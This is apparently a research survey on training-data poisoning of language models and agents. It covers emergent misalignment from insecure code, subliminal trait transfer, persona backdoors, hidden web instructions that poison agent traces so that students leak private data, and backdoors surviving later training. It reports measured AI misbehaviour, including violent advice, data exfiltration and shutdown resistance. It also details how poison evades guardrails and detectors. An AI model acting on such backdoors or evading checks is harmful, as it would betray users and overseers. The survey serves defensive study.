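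*Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) had made a related argument about finished models. People use public rankings to find strong models, so an attacker who plants a malicious behaviour in a model without losing its high rank could reach many users. This argument requires only that the poison does not lower the scores, and the *Thought-Transfer* results support that weaker claim well.

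In BRIDGE, the injected habits caused the improvement, whereas in *Thought-Transfer* the useful and harmful material only share a dataset. A defender who could find the ten bad examples could therefore delete them and probably keep the gain. A habit that raised scores and was itself harmful would be a worse problem, because removing it would also reduce the model's ability.

### Checks on the reasoning traces

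Finding the ten examples is difficult. Chaudhari and colleagues tested two checks on 100 poisoned and 100 clean traces. One measured perplexity, or how poorly a language model predicts a text, on the theory that altered text reads less naturally. A threshold that removed 15% of the poisoned traces also removed 18% of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than deleting traces at random.

For the other check, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to score each trace from 1 to 10 for logical consistency, looking for digressions as well as errors. It did better than the first check but still missed most of the poisoned traces. At a false positive rate of 2%, it caught only 4% of them. At 14%, it caught 41% of those from one version of the attack and 18% of those from the version used for the results in the table. If a dataset had 990 clean examples and ten poisoned with the version used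 in the table, the 14% setting would discard about 139 clean examples and catch about two poisoned ones. The scores separated clean from poisoned traces more clearly when the planted behaviour was unrelated to the problem's subject.

These rates are hard to apply elsewhere because the poisoned traces all came from organic chemistry, while the clean ones covered physics, maths, biology and crossword puzzles. Some of the differences in score, or the lack of them, could reflect the subject rather than the poison. A fairer test would compare poisoned chemistry traces with clean ones.

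Both checks also examine one trace at a time. A single mention of an unfamiliar textbook is unremarkable, but the same title might attract attention if it appeared in ten traces that supposedly arrived at it independently. These experiments didn't look for such repetition, which is one of the more general methods for screening datasets.

*Critical-CoT* (2026) instead defends the model itself against backdoors in its reasoning. Its evaluation measures separately whether the planted step still appears in the trace and whether the final answer is the one the attacker wanted. The distinction matters because a model may correctly recognise a trigger and still give the attacker's answer. The evaluation also reports how often the defence flags harmless inputs. However, the method targets backdoors with triggers, and *Thought-Transfer* needs no trigger beyond an ordinary question on the right topic.

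### What a better benchmark score can tell a developer

If a model scores higher on MATH-500 after fine-tuning, and the gain persists over repeated runs, the developer can conclude that the data improved its maths. But the score is almost no evidence about planted behaviour. The benchmarks include no requests for textbook recommendations or privacy advice, and poisoned and clean training gave similar results on the questions they do include. Benchmark scores alone wouldn't reveal the planted behaviour, even alongside scores from a model trained on a trusted clean dataset.

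Asking the right questions would help a great deal, because these behaviours appear often. If the false claim about VPNs appears in 22% of relevant answers, ten relevant questions have about a 92% chance of producing it at least once. The tester must still recognise that something is wrong. A chemist would notice the false claim about aromatic molecules, but a VPN recommendation could easily pass as ordinary advice unless the tester put the same questions to the original model, which never recommended that VPN in 100 answers.

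## Narrow or harmless-looking data that changes a model broadly

In *Thought-Transfer*, the planted behaviour was visible in the training data, because the name of the invented textbook appeared in some of the reasoning traces. In three findings from 2025, the behaviour appeared nowhere in the examples, so reading them would have given a developer little idea of what the model would learn. Models trained on insecure code gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, models trained on harmless facts took on a persona that none of the facts mentioned, and models trained on lists of numbers acquired another model's preference for a particular animal.

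### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

In *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned chat models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that the user didn't request and the assistant doesn't mention. They then asked the models everyday questions, such as how to make money quickly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that, in some answers, the fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-4o told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for eradicating humanity. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original model never did.

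This spread from a narrow task to broad bad behaviour is called emergent misalignment. Most studies measure it by having a second model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (roughly, how well it fits human values and interests) and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The coherence threshold is meant to exclude nonsense.

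Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, trained four large models on the same insecure code and, as a control, on secure code. The table shows average alignment scores on the eight questions, with 30 answers per question.

| Model | Before training | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
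| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code lowered the score in all four models, and by twice as much in GPT-4.1 as in GPT-4o. Secure code lowered Qwen3-235B's score too, by 11 points, so not all of that model's decline with insecure code comes from the flaws in the code.

A common explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in general training, and later training selects one of them, the helpful assistant. Unrequested security flaws fit a malicious character better than a competent assistant, so training on them moves the model towards that character, and the model picks up the character's other habits too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found support for this inside OpenAI's models. They compared activations (the numbers a model computes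 as it processes text) before and after fine-tuning, and identified a "toxic persona" pattern that controlled the effect more strongly than any other. Persona vectors, a tool for screening training data, build on a similar idea.

### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues also trained models on a version of the dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on security. The assistant's code was identical, but these models did not become broadly misaligned. They proposed that a helpful assistant would plausibly write such code for a teacher, so training on it would not push the model towards a malicious character. If so, a checker that examined only the code couldn't distinguish the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

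Later tests suggest that this control can also cause misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the teaching version and again saw almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they reworded the questions to resemble the teaching requests, the share rose to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers even without such rewording. After the same number of training steps, three runs on the teaching version produced 4.5% to 7.25% misaligned answers, compared with 1.75% to 4.25% for three runs on the ordinary insecure code. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the teaching version may not be worse, but in that experiment it was clearly not a harmless control.

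Dubiński and colleagues found the same hidden effect when they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, and GPT-4.1 to fewer than 2.1%. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, training on a mixture with only 20% insecure code raised those rates to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. In effect, the harmless data had turned a general fault into a backdoor with a trigger nobody had chosen. The smallest share of insecure code they tested was 5%, far more than an outsider could realistically contribute to a mixture of millions of examples.

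### Harmless facts that add up to a persona

Training examples with nothing wrong in them can cause shifts similar to those caused by insecure code, whose faults are at least recognisable. In one experiment in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues trained a model on outdated names for birds, and it behaved as if it were living in the 19th century.

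Another of their datasets contained 90 answers about personal tastes and life history, each harmless by itself, which together matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The dataset also contained about 3,000 ordinary examples, which lacked a formatting instruction that the 90 shared. After training, GPT-4.1 normally identified itself as ChatGPT and behaved well, but when a prompt contained the formatting instruction, it could answer as Hitler and become misaligned on unrelated subjects. Dubiński and colleagues later found that, with the formatting instruction present, the model gave Hitler as its name in 31% of answers and was misaligned in 11% of its answers to the standard questions.

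Facts that are harmless individually can together identify one person. If each of ten unrelated facts is true of one person in ten, all ten will be true of about one person in ten billion. The model has already learned a lot about that person from its general training, so it can fill in their other traits, including views that appear nowhere in the dataset.

Dubiński and colleagues tried to prevent the effect with inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt to the training examples so that the odd behaviour seems requested. The persona then disappeared from ordinary use in nine of ten training runs. But it returned in nearly 100% of answers when the same system prompt was present, and sometimes appeared with prompts that shared only a few words with that prompt or asked for the opposite.

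Political leanings can spread in the same way. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained a model on 200 dry answers to economics questions that leaned left or right. The model's views then shifted in the same direction on subjects far from economics. Datasets about musical taste had a similar effect, as did some that imitated real business uses, such as answers for a human resources department. A company could plausibly assemble data like this without noticing the slant.

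### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, an effect that is even harder to see. In their main experiment, they told a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl much more often than before. The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or reasoning traces, and it could transmit misaligned behaviour too.

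The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student had started as the same model. This suggests that the lists contained slight statistical traces of how that particular model behaves when told to love owls, rather than a coded message that any reader could decipher, and that only a model with the same internals would react to those traces in the same way. Developers often train a model on text that it or a close relative has written, so this condition is easy to meet by accident.

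A teacher model can pass on a preference through ordinary sentences as well as through lists of numbers. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, used a teacher with a favourite animal to paraphrase sentences, and strictly filtered out any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Training a student on the remaining paraphrases increased its preference for the animal by up to 19 percentage points. The student picked up the preference even when the sentences contradicted it.

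### Two explanations of subliminal learning

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, explain the effect as the sum of many weak correlations. Let s be a system prompt such as "you love owls", p a question and r an answer. Their hypothesis is that, for any combination of the three:

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here φ(s) is a list of numbers that represents the system prompt, ψ(p, r) is a list that represents the question and answer, and the dot is the same inner product as in the co-influence calculation for BRIDGE. Lists of about 10,000 numbers capture much of a model's behaviour. Subtracting the same expression for an empty system prompt, written ∅, gives a score for each training example:

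log Pr(r | p, s) − log Pr(r | p, ∅) ≈ (φ(s) − φ(∅)) · ψ(p, r)

The score is positive if the system prompt makes the answer more likely. "I love owls" scores high, while a list of numbers scores close to zero. But lists written by an owl-loving teacher tend to score slightly above zero. Fine-tuning moves the model in the direction of the sum of all the examples, so these small scores add up.

If the owl prompt makes each list 1% more likely, each list scores about 0.01, and 10,000 lists add up to about 100. An openly owl-loving answer that the prompt makes 100 times more likely scores about 4.6. In this simplified picture, the lists together influence the model as much as more than 20 such answers.

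The theory predicts that ordinary data also contains such correlations. Aden-Ali and colleagues tested this on preference data, the answer pairs used in DPO, by choosing existing pairs that correlated with a target behaviour. A model trained on a selection that contained no Spanish began to answer in Spanish. The theory assumes that fine-tuning changes φ but leaves ψ almost fixed, and that ψ is roughly the same in different models. Syla and Li (2026) spell out this strong assumption in lecture notes with the same title.

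Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examine the models' activations. A steering vector is a list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They compared the average change that a prompt such as "You love cats" makes to the teacher's activations with the average change that fine-tuning makes to the student's, and found that the two pointed in very similar directions. When they removed this direction from the teacher as it wrote the lists, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Reversing the change along the student's own direction after training removed more than half of the preference it had acquired.

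They argue that adding such a vector makes the model talk about cats and also slightly changes unrelated choices, such as which number comes next, in ways that depend on the particular model. Filtering removes the talk about cats but leaves the changes to unrelated choices. A student model with the same internals can best imitate those number choices by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the same number choices would correspond to a different vector, or to none.

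This account also helps predict which traits a student will pick up. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals in each of three models, and students generally picked up the animals that steering could induce. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, steering failed completely for four animals, and the student picked up none of them.

The explanations are mostly compatible, since both treat a system prompt as a direction that training can reproduce. They differ on transfer between models. The steering account explains why number lists rarely affect a different model, while Aden-Ali and colleagues predicted transfer between model families and found it in preference data. The kind of data may explain the difference. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, note that transfer between models is possible when the questions cover many subjects, as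 they did in *Phantom Transfer*. Using data from an unrelated model therefore reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

### How common and how robust the effects are

Domingues and colleagues ran the broadest test of emergent misalignment so far, with 13 fine-tuning datasets and eight openly available models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They tested eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination, and excluded questions on the subject of the training data. They measured how much each behaviour's rate rose as a share of the largest rise possible. If deception goes from 20% to 60%, it has risen 40 points out of a possible 80, which gives a score of 0.5.

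The averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Insecure code, the original dataset, produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 across the eight models on the original eight questions, although the separate measure of discrimination rose by 0.18. The same data had a strong effect on Costa and Vicente's much larger models, but the two studies also used different training settings, so it isn't clear whether size, settings or something else explains the difference.

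The two newest models in the test were the least affected, but this may not mean that the problem is fading. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, still had a deception score of 0.425 after fine-tuning, though its rate was already high before. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of its 64 layers. This may explain its result more than any resistance to the data.

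Damage from fine-tuning can also look like misalignment. The share of coherent answers fell in all eight models, and since the scoring leaves out incoherent answers, the ones that remain may not be typical. But Qwen3-8B, which lost the most coherence (26.5 percentage points), had only a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour, and Costa and Vicente found no statistically detectable loss of general knowledge in their four models. Damage probably inflates some published rates, but it doesn't account for the whole effect.

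The measurements are also fragile. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of this kind need stronger evidence. They found that scoring the same answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changed the misalignment rate. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter model by fine-tuning it on risky financial advice. The model then seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and to resist a second round of bad advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and the model no longer resisted the second round.

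Wang and colleagues had reported that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model, but Dubiński and colleagues found that some misalignment can remain after many more. After training on 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.1% of the standard questions, but to 0.41% when the prompt resembled the insecure code. The 0.41% rate is low, but the original model's was zero.

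Other results suggest that the effect is more regular than these objections imply. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), all four models became misaligned on all three datasets tested, including models whose general training had emphasised well-behaved AI. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compared how strongly models showed a trait on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects. Across many training settings and both Qwen and Llama models, the two rates followed roughly the same line after a standard statistical transformation. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along that line, so it weakened the trait on other subjects only by also weakening it on the trained subject.

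Subliminal learning seems to be the harder effect to reproduce. Blank and colleagues got it when they trained adapters but not when they trained all of a model's parameters, and it was much weaker in Gemma-3-4b than in Qwen2.5-7B. These results may partly reflect the training settings, because Hu and colleagues changed how the student model was trained and produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it.

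Few studies have directly tested the strongest current models, and most of the work on closed models used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. However, some evidence comes from real products. According to *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reported that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, and it used the finding to improve the training of the next version. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) cites a similar report from OpenAI, in which a quirk trained into one persona appeared throughout a deployed model. Neither case was an attack, but both show that a leading developer can miss such an effect in its own data.

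### Judging one example and judging a dataset

A code scanner could flag many of the insecure programs, but its output would not suggest that training on them could make a model praise dictators. The biographical answers would pass any check of individual examples, because each is harmless and the pattern appears only across all 90. Even someone who carefully read the whole dataset of number lists would find nothing suspicious.

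Ye and colleagues measured how well people predict such effects. They built 6,575 small datasets, each of which made a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or acting distressed. Many of the datasets looked like ordinary training data. The effects were often modest, and some did not recur when the team repeated the training. Machine learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours they expected. In 63% of trials, they chose a behaviour that the dataset did produce, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time because most datasets produced several. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was right in 86% of trials, but it often answered "resisting shutdown", which was correct for two-thirds of the datasets. Counting only the behaviour each dataset was built to produce, the model was right in 57% of trials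 and the researchers in 21%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A capable model can therefore pick up patterns across a dataset that experts miss, which is one reason to give an auditing agent the whole dataset.

SALVE, a method from Hu and colleagues, searches for a system prompt that would make the original model more likely to write the dataset as a whole, which avoids the need to read the data for meaning. It first learns a string of numbers that works like such a prompt, then has the model put it into words, and keeps the sentences that most improve the model's predictions. Hu and colleagues tested it on datasets of 10,000 number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while prompts found by seven widely used search methods never did.

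SALVE needs access to the model's parameters, and its main test covers simple preferences that came from a system prompt. It can also find a trait in data that would not have changed the student, so a positive result calls for a closer look but doesn't prove harm. However, it uses evidence that a filter checking one example at a time discards. In the simplified owl dataset, where the prompt makes each list 1% more likely, a filter that flagged only lists at least twice as likely under the prompt would let all 10,000 through. A threshold low enough to catch them would also flag a large share of ordinary lists, because chance makes many of those slightly more likely under the prompt.

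## Training data for AI agents: how few examples suffice, and whether later training removes the effect

A planted behaviour changes the text a chatbot shows its user, but in an AI agent it can also lead to actions. The program around the model, called a harness, runs any commands or tool calls in the model's output and returns the results, so that the model can choose its next step. As Syros and colleagues point out, these actions often run with the user's permissions, so a planted behaviour could delete files or send private data to a stranger. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article by Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and models can let an attacker run code on a victim's computer.

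Agents learn from traces, which record what an agent observed at each step, such as a web page or a tool's output, and what it did next. Human demonstrations are expensive, so many developers have a strong "teacher" model use websites and tools, then fine-tune a cheaper "student" model on its traces. An attacker who controls a page the teacher visits can therefore influence the training data without access to the dataset.

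### Three ways to plant a data leak

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, tested this route and two older ones. The planted behaviour was always to send private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared in what the agent observed. They used the benchmarks τ-Bench, where an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools, and WebArena, where it carries out tasks on websites.

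The simplest route is direct poisoning, in which the attacker supplies some of the traces. Boisvert and colleagues added poisoned traces to 4,000 clean ones from the τ-Bench shop. The leak never occurred with 40 poisoned traces, but it occurred in 1.02% of test tasks with 80 and in 97.13% with 100. In the WebArena dataset, which contained about 45,000 single steps, it took at least 225 poisoned steps to have any effect, and 454 produced the leak in 99.1% of tasks. Because the threshold is so sharp, a filter that removes half of the poison might stop the attack completely or make almost no difference, depending on how many poisoned examples remain.

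In the second scenario, the attacker supplies a model that already has a backdoor, and the developer fine-tunes it on clean data. The leak still occurred in over 90% of τ-Bench tasks after training on up to 5,000 clean examples. However, only 70 of those examples came from τ-Bench, and they were about the airline, while the backdoor came from the shop data. WebArena was a stricter test of whether the backdoor survives, because the clean data came from the same source as the poisoned data, but the attack success rate stayed at 100%.

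Boisvert and colleagues tested a new route, environment poisoning, by hiding instructions in web pages and tool outputs that a teacher model read while producing training traces. In some traces, the teacher obeyed them. In the web experiment, a poisoned trace entered the dataset only if it passed two steps, in which other models gave it a goal and graded its quality. The final datasets had 200 poisoned traces out of 4,000 for τ-Bench and 1,242 poisoned steps out of about 54,000 for WebArena. Before being fine-tuned on this data, the student models obeyed the hidden instructions in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. Afterwards, they obeyed in 100% and 91.65%. Because the trigger was the hidden instruction itself, the experiment shows that poisoned traces can make a student far more obedient to one instruction, but not that an attacker could plant an innocent-looking trigger this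 way.

Performance on ordinary tasks did not reveal the poisoning. After environment poisoning, success on these tasks rose from 22.6% to 43.8% on τ-Bench and from 0.6% to 16.3% on WebArena. As in *Thought-Transfer*, the comparison is with a model that had not been fine-tuned, and the gains probably came from the clean traces. But in the direct-poisoning experiments, the poisoned models did about as well as models fine-tuned on clean data alone.

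### Why general-purpose safety checks missed the leak

Boisvert and colleagues screened the datasets with four guardrail models, which are trained to flag harmful content. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned items on either benchmark. The model that caught the most on τ-Bench, 7.8%, also flagged 51.8% of the harmless items, because customer service conversations are full of addresses and card numbers.

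One of the four, AprielGuard, was better at spotting hidden instructions in web pages. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned web steps without flagging any harmless ones, compared with 9.7% of the poisoned items on τ-Bench. Filtering the web data with AprielGuard would leave about 380 poisoned steps. Boisvert and colleagues argue that these would still be enough for an attack, since 225 had some effect in the direct-poisoning experiment. However, the two experiments used different triggers, so training a model on the filtered data would be a better test.

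Watch the Weights, also tested in the study, is a detector that compares a model's parameters before and after fine-tuning, finds the main directions of change, and flags inputs whose activations align unusually with those directions. It flagged every malicious input, but also 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and all harmless WebArena samples. The detector learns what is normal from clean data, and the clean data for τ-Bench was mostly general tool use, so ordinary airline tasks looked abnormal. These results show how the method performs without representative clean data, which someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger may well lack.

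Large general-purpose models did better as judges of an agent's actions, but only on one benchmark. GPT-5 mini caught every malicious action on WebArena with no false alarms, but on τ-Bench it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless actions. The larger GPT-5 caught only 29% of malicious actions even on WebArena. Sending data to another server is often a legitimate part of an agent's job, so a judge has to decide whether the user's request called for it.

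### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers often report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. If an attack's success depended on this percentage, larger datasets would be safer, because an attacker would have to contribute more poisoned data to reach it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used the usual proportion of about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smallest sizes. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger.

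The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data made little difference. Souly and colleagues found this when they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They then used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. For datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, which is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

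They summarised the GPT-3.5 results with a fitted formula:

ASR ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

ASR is the attack success rate, n is the total number of examples, and β is the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, which moves ASR towards 1. Dataset size has much less influence. For a success rate of 80%, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 raises the required β by only about five. The formula gives a threshold of between 30 and 40 examples, which is lower than in the experiments, so it predicts the trend better than the exact number.

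A plausible explanation is that clean examples almost never contain the trigger, so they teach the model very little about what to do when it appears. Adding more of them therefore does little to counteract the poisoned examples.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When Souly and colleagues reduced the learning rate for GPT-3.5 by a factor of 16, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. Poisoned examples concentrated at the start of fine-tuning were mostly ineffective, because the clean examples that followed gradually removed the backdoor. In further experiments on general training, the attack needed more poisoned examples in total when more of them were packed into each batch (the group of examples behind one training update). The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

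### Twelve models and the same ten examples

Souly and colleagues varied the amount of clean data, whereas *PoisonForge* kept it fixed and varied the model and the content of the poison. It trained 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, each on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. In the poisoned examples, a poem or story contained a detail chosen by the attacker, such as a particular year or place. The only trigger was the type of task.

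On the main task, writing a poem from a title, the attack succeeded 38.8% of the time on average. In each model's most vulnerable configuration, the success rate ranged from 57.1% for Mistral-7B to 91.5% for Qwen-3-8B. The chosen content appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks. Model size had no clear effect. After accounting for the other factors, its correlation with attack success was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

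The content of each poisoned example mattered far more. When the model had to insert one fixed word or name, the average success rate was 57.7% with examples that mentioned it five times and 26.0% with examples that mentioned it once. Longer answers weakened the attack. With a single mention, success fell from 33.7% for 100-word texts to 11.4% for 1,000-word texts. The models could also learn a category instead of a word. When the poison contained seven different years, the models inserted 39 on average, and 82% of the years in their answers had never appeared in the poisoned data. A filter that searched the answers for the seven known years would therefore miss most of the effect.

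The training method made the largest difference. The average success rate was 43.1% with LoRA, which trains a small adapter, and only 4.7% when training changed all the model's parameters. *PoisonForge* attributes this to dilution, meaning that the effect of ten examples weakens when it spreads over the whole model. But full training also used a learning rate ten times lower, and Souly and colleagues found that a lower learning rate can greatly increase the number of poisoned examples needed. Full training doesn't reliably protect against poisoning, since Boisvert and colleagues trained all the parameters and reached a success rate of almost 100% with more poisoned data.

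### When the count matters and when the proportion does

Syros and colleagues needed far more poisoned examples to plant malicious commands in coding agents. Adding up to 240 poisoned traces to about 2,400 clean ones sometimes produced the behaviour on tasks like those in training, but never in unfamiliar code repositories. With about 600 poisoned traces, the average success rate there was 32.7% to 63.4%, depending on the model and the command. With about 1,200, it was 84.1% to 94.8%.

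| Study | Planted behaviour | Clean data | Poisoned items | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish | 6 to 260 billion tokens | 250 | Successful at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | About 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 | Over 80% |
| *PoisonForge* | Chosen content in poems | 1,000 examples | 10 | 38.8% on average |
| Boisvert and colleagues | Data leak, τ-Bench | 4,000 traces | 100 | 97.1% |
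| Boisvert and colleagues | Data leak, WebArena | 45,000 steps | 454 | 99.1% |
| Syros and colleagues | Malicious command in unfamiliar code | 2,400 traces | 1,200 | 84.1% to 94.8% |

The items in the table range from a single web step to a whole coding session, so the counts are hard to compare. Most of the studies also kept the clean data fixed, so adding poison raised both the count and the proportion, and their effects can't be separated. The experiments by Souly and colleagues are the exception. They support the limited conclusion that, for a given backdoor and training procedure, the count matters much more than the proportion when the poison is mixed randomly into the data.

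The number of poisoned examples needed to plant one behaviour is a poor guide to the number needed for another. A model easily learns to produce gibberish after a trigger, and the test of that behaviour looked much like the training text. A coding agent has to recognise the trigger in unfamiliar surroundings and then produce a working command. The choice of trigger also matters: in a WebArena experiment with 5% poison, a trigger made of meaningful text led to the leak in 98.2% of tasks, while a random-looking one of the same length did so in only 8.4%. Raising the poison to 25% increased the random-looking trigger's rate to 59.0%, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 21.6% to 11.4%.

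The proportion of poisoned examples probably matters more when the clean data contains examples that contradict them. *PoisonForge* didn't test this, because its clean data contained none of the targeted tasks. The ten poisoned examples were 1% of the dataset but 100% of the examples of their own task. If the developer had included 500 ordinary poems, training on them would have worked directly against inserting the attacker's year. With a trigger, few clean examples contradict the poison, which may be why the number of poisoned examples matters so much for backdoors.

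Syros and colleagues deliberately paired each poisoned trace with a contradicting example, a clean copy without the trigger, so that the model would learn to misbehave only when the trigger was present. With these copies included, poisoned traces made up 25% of the training data at what they call a 50% poison rate, which they measured against the original clean traces.

### Backdoors planted before the model becomes an agent

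Poison introduced during pretraining must survive all later training to affect the finished agent. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests whether it does, using models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text and linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. The models then went through clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

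The result depended heavily on which of two triggers was used. One was a kind of text that might already be on the target's computer, and the other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the attack success rates after all three stages.

| Model size | Text already on the target's computer | Rare string |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
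| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 answers contains the malicious command, so these figures can be much higher than the share of answers that contain it. If every answer had an independent 8% chance of containing the command, about 93% of prompts would count as successes. The 4-billion-parameter agent's 92.7% figure is therefore, by itself, consistent with any average rate per answer from about 8% to 92.7%. The measure suits an attacker who needs only one success over many uses, but it can't be compared with rates based on one answer per prompt.

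Success rose with model size, whereas in *PoisonForge* size had no clear effect. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, which may explain the difference, since *PoisonForge* had no later training. The researchers tested no models above 4 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

The experiment also shows roughly how much poison it takes to plant a lasting backdoor. Using the rare string and the largest model, the researchers reduced the poison from 0.1% of the text to 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. After all three stages, the success rate was 1.4%, compared with 20.0% for the full amount in a matching run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents, but their backdoor only produced gibberish. Each reduced amount had only one training run, and an intermediate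 amount gave a lower rate of 0.8%, so the small figures are imprecise. But the model never produced the command on the same tasks without the trigger, which suggests that some of the backdoor remained.

### What weakens a backdoor in later training

Training works best against a backdoor when it directly opposes the planted behaviour. After teaching GPT-3.5 to switch to German, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples reduced the attack success rate to below 30%, even though they didn't contain the trigger. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia-6.9B, an openly available model that had acquired its backdoor during general training. SFT on good behaviour was also the most effective defence in *Sleeper Agents*, especially for smaller models. But a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write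 examples that oppose it.

Clean data removes a backdoor more slowly when it doesn't address the behaviour. When the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, the backdoor had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples. Few developers would keep training for that long just as a precaution.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* tests whether a backdoor survives a more realistic training sequence for coding agents. The attacker supplies a model that uploads a file of passwords and keys when it reads code containing a trigger. The developer then trains the model on 5,000 successful coding sessions, followed by 150 steps of RL on coding problems. Before this training, the attack succeeded on all 100 test cases for each model. The table shows how often it still succeeded afterwards, for the original backdoor and for one the attacker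 had modified to last longer.

| Model size | Original, after SFT | Original, after RL | Modified, after SFT | Modified, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

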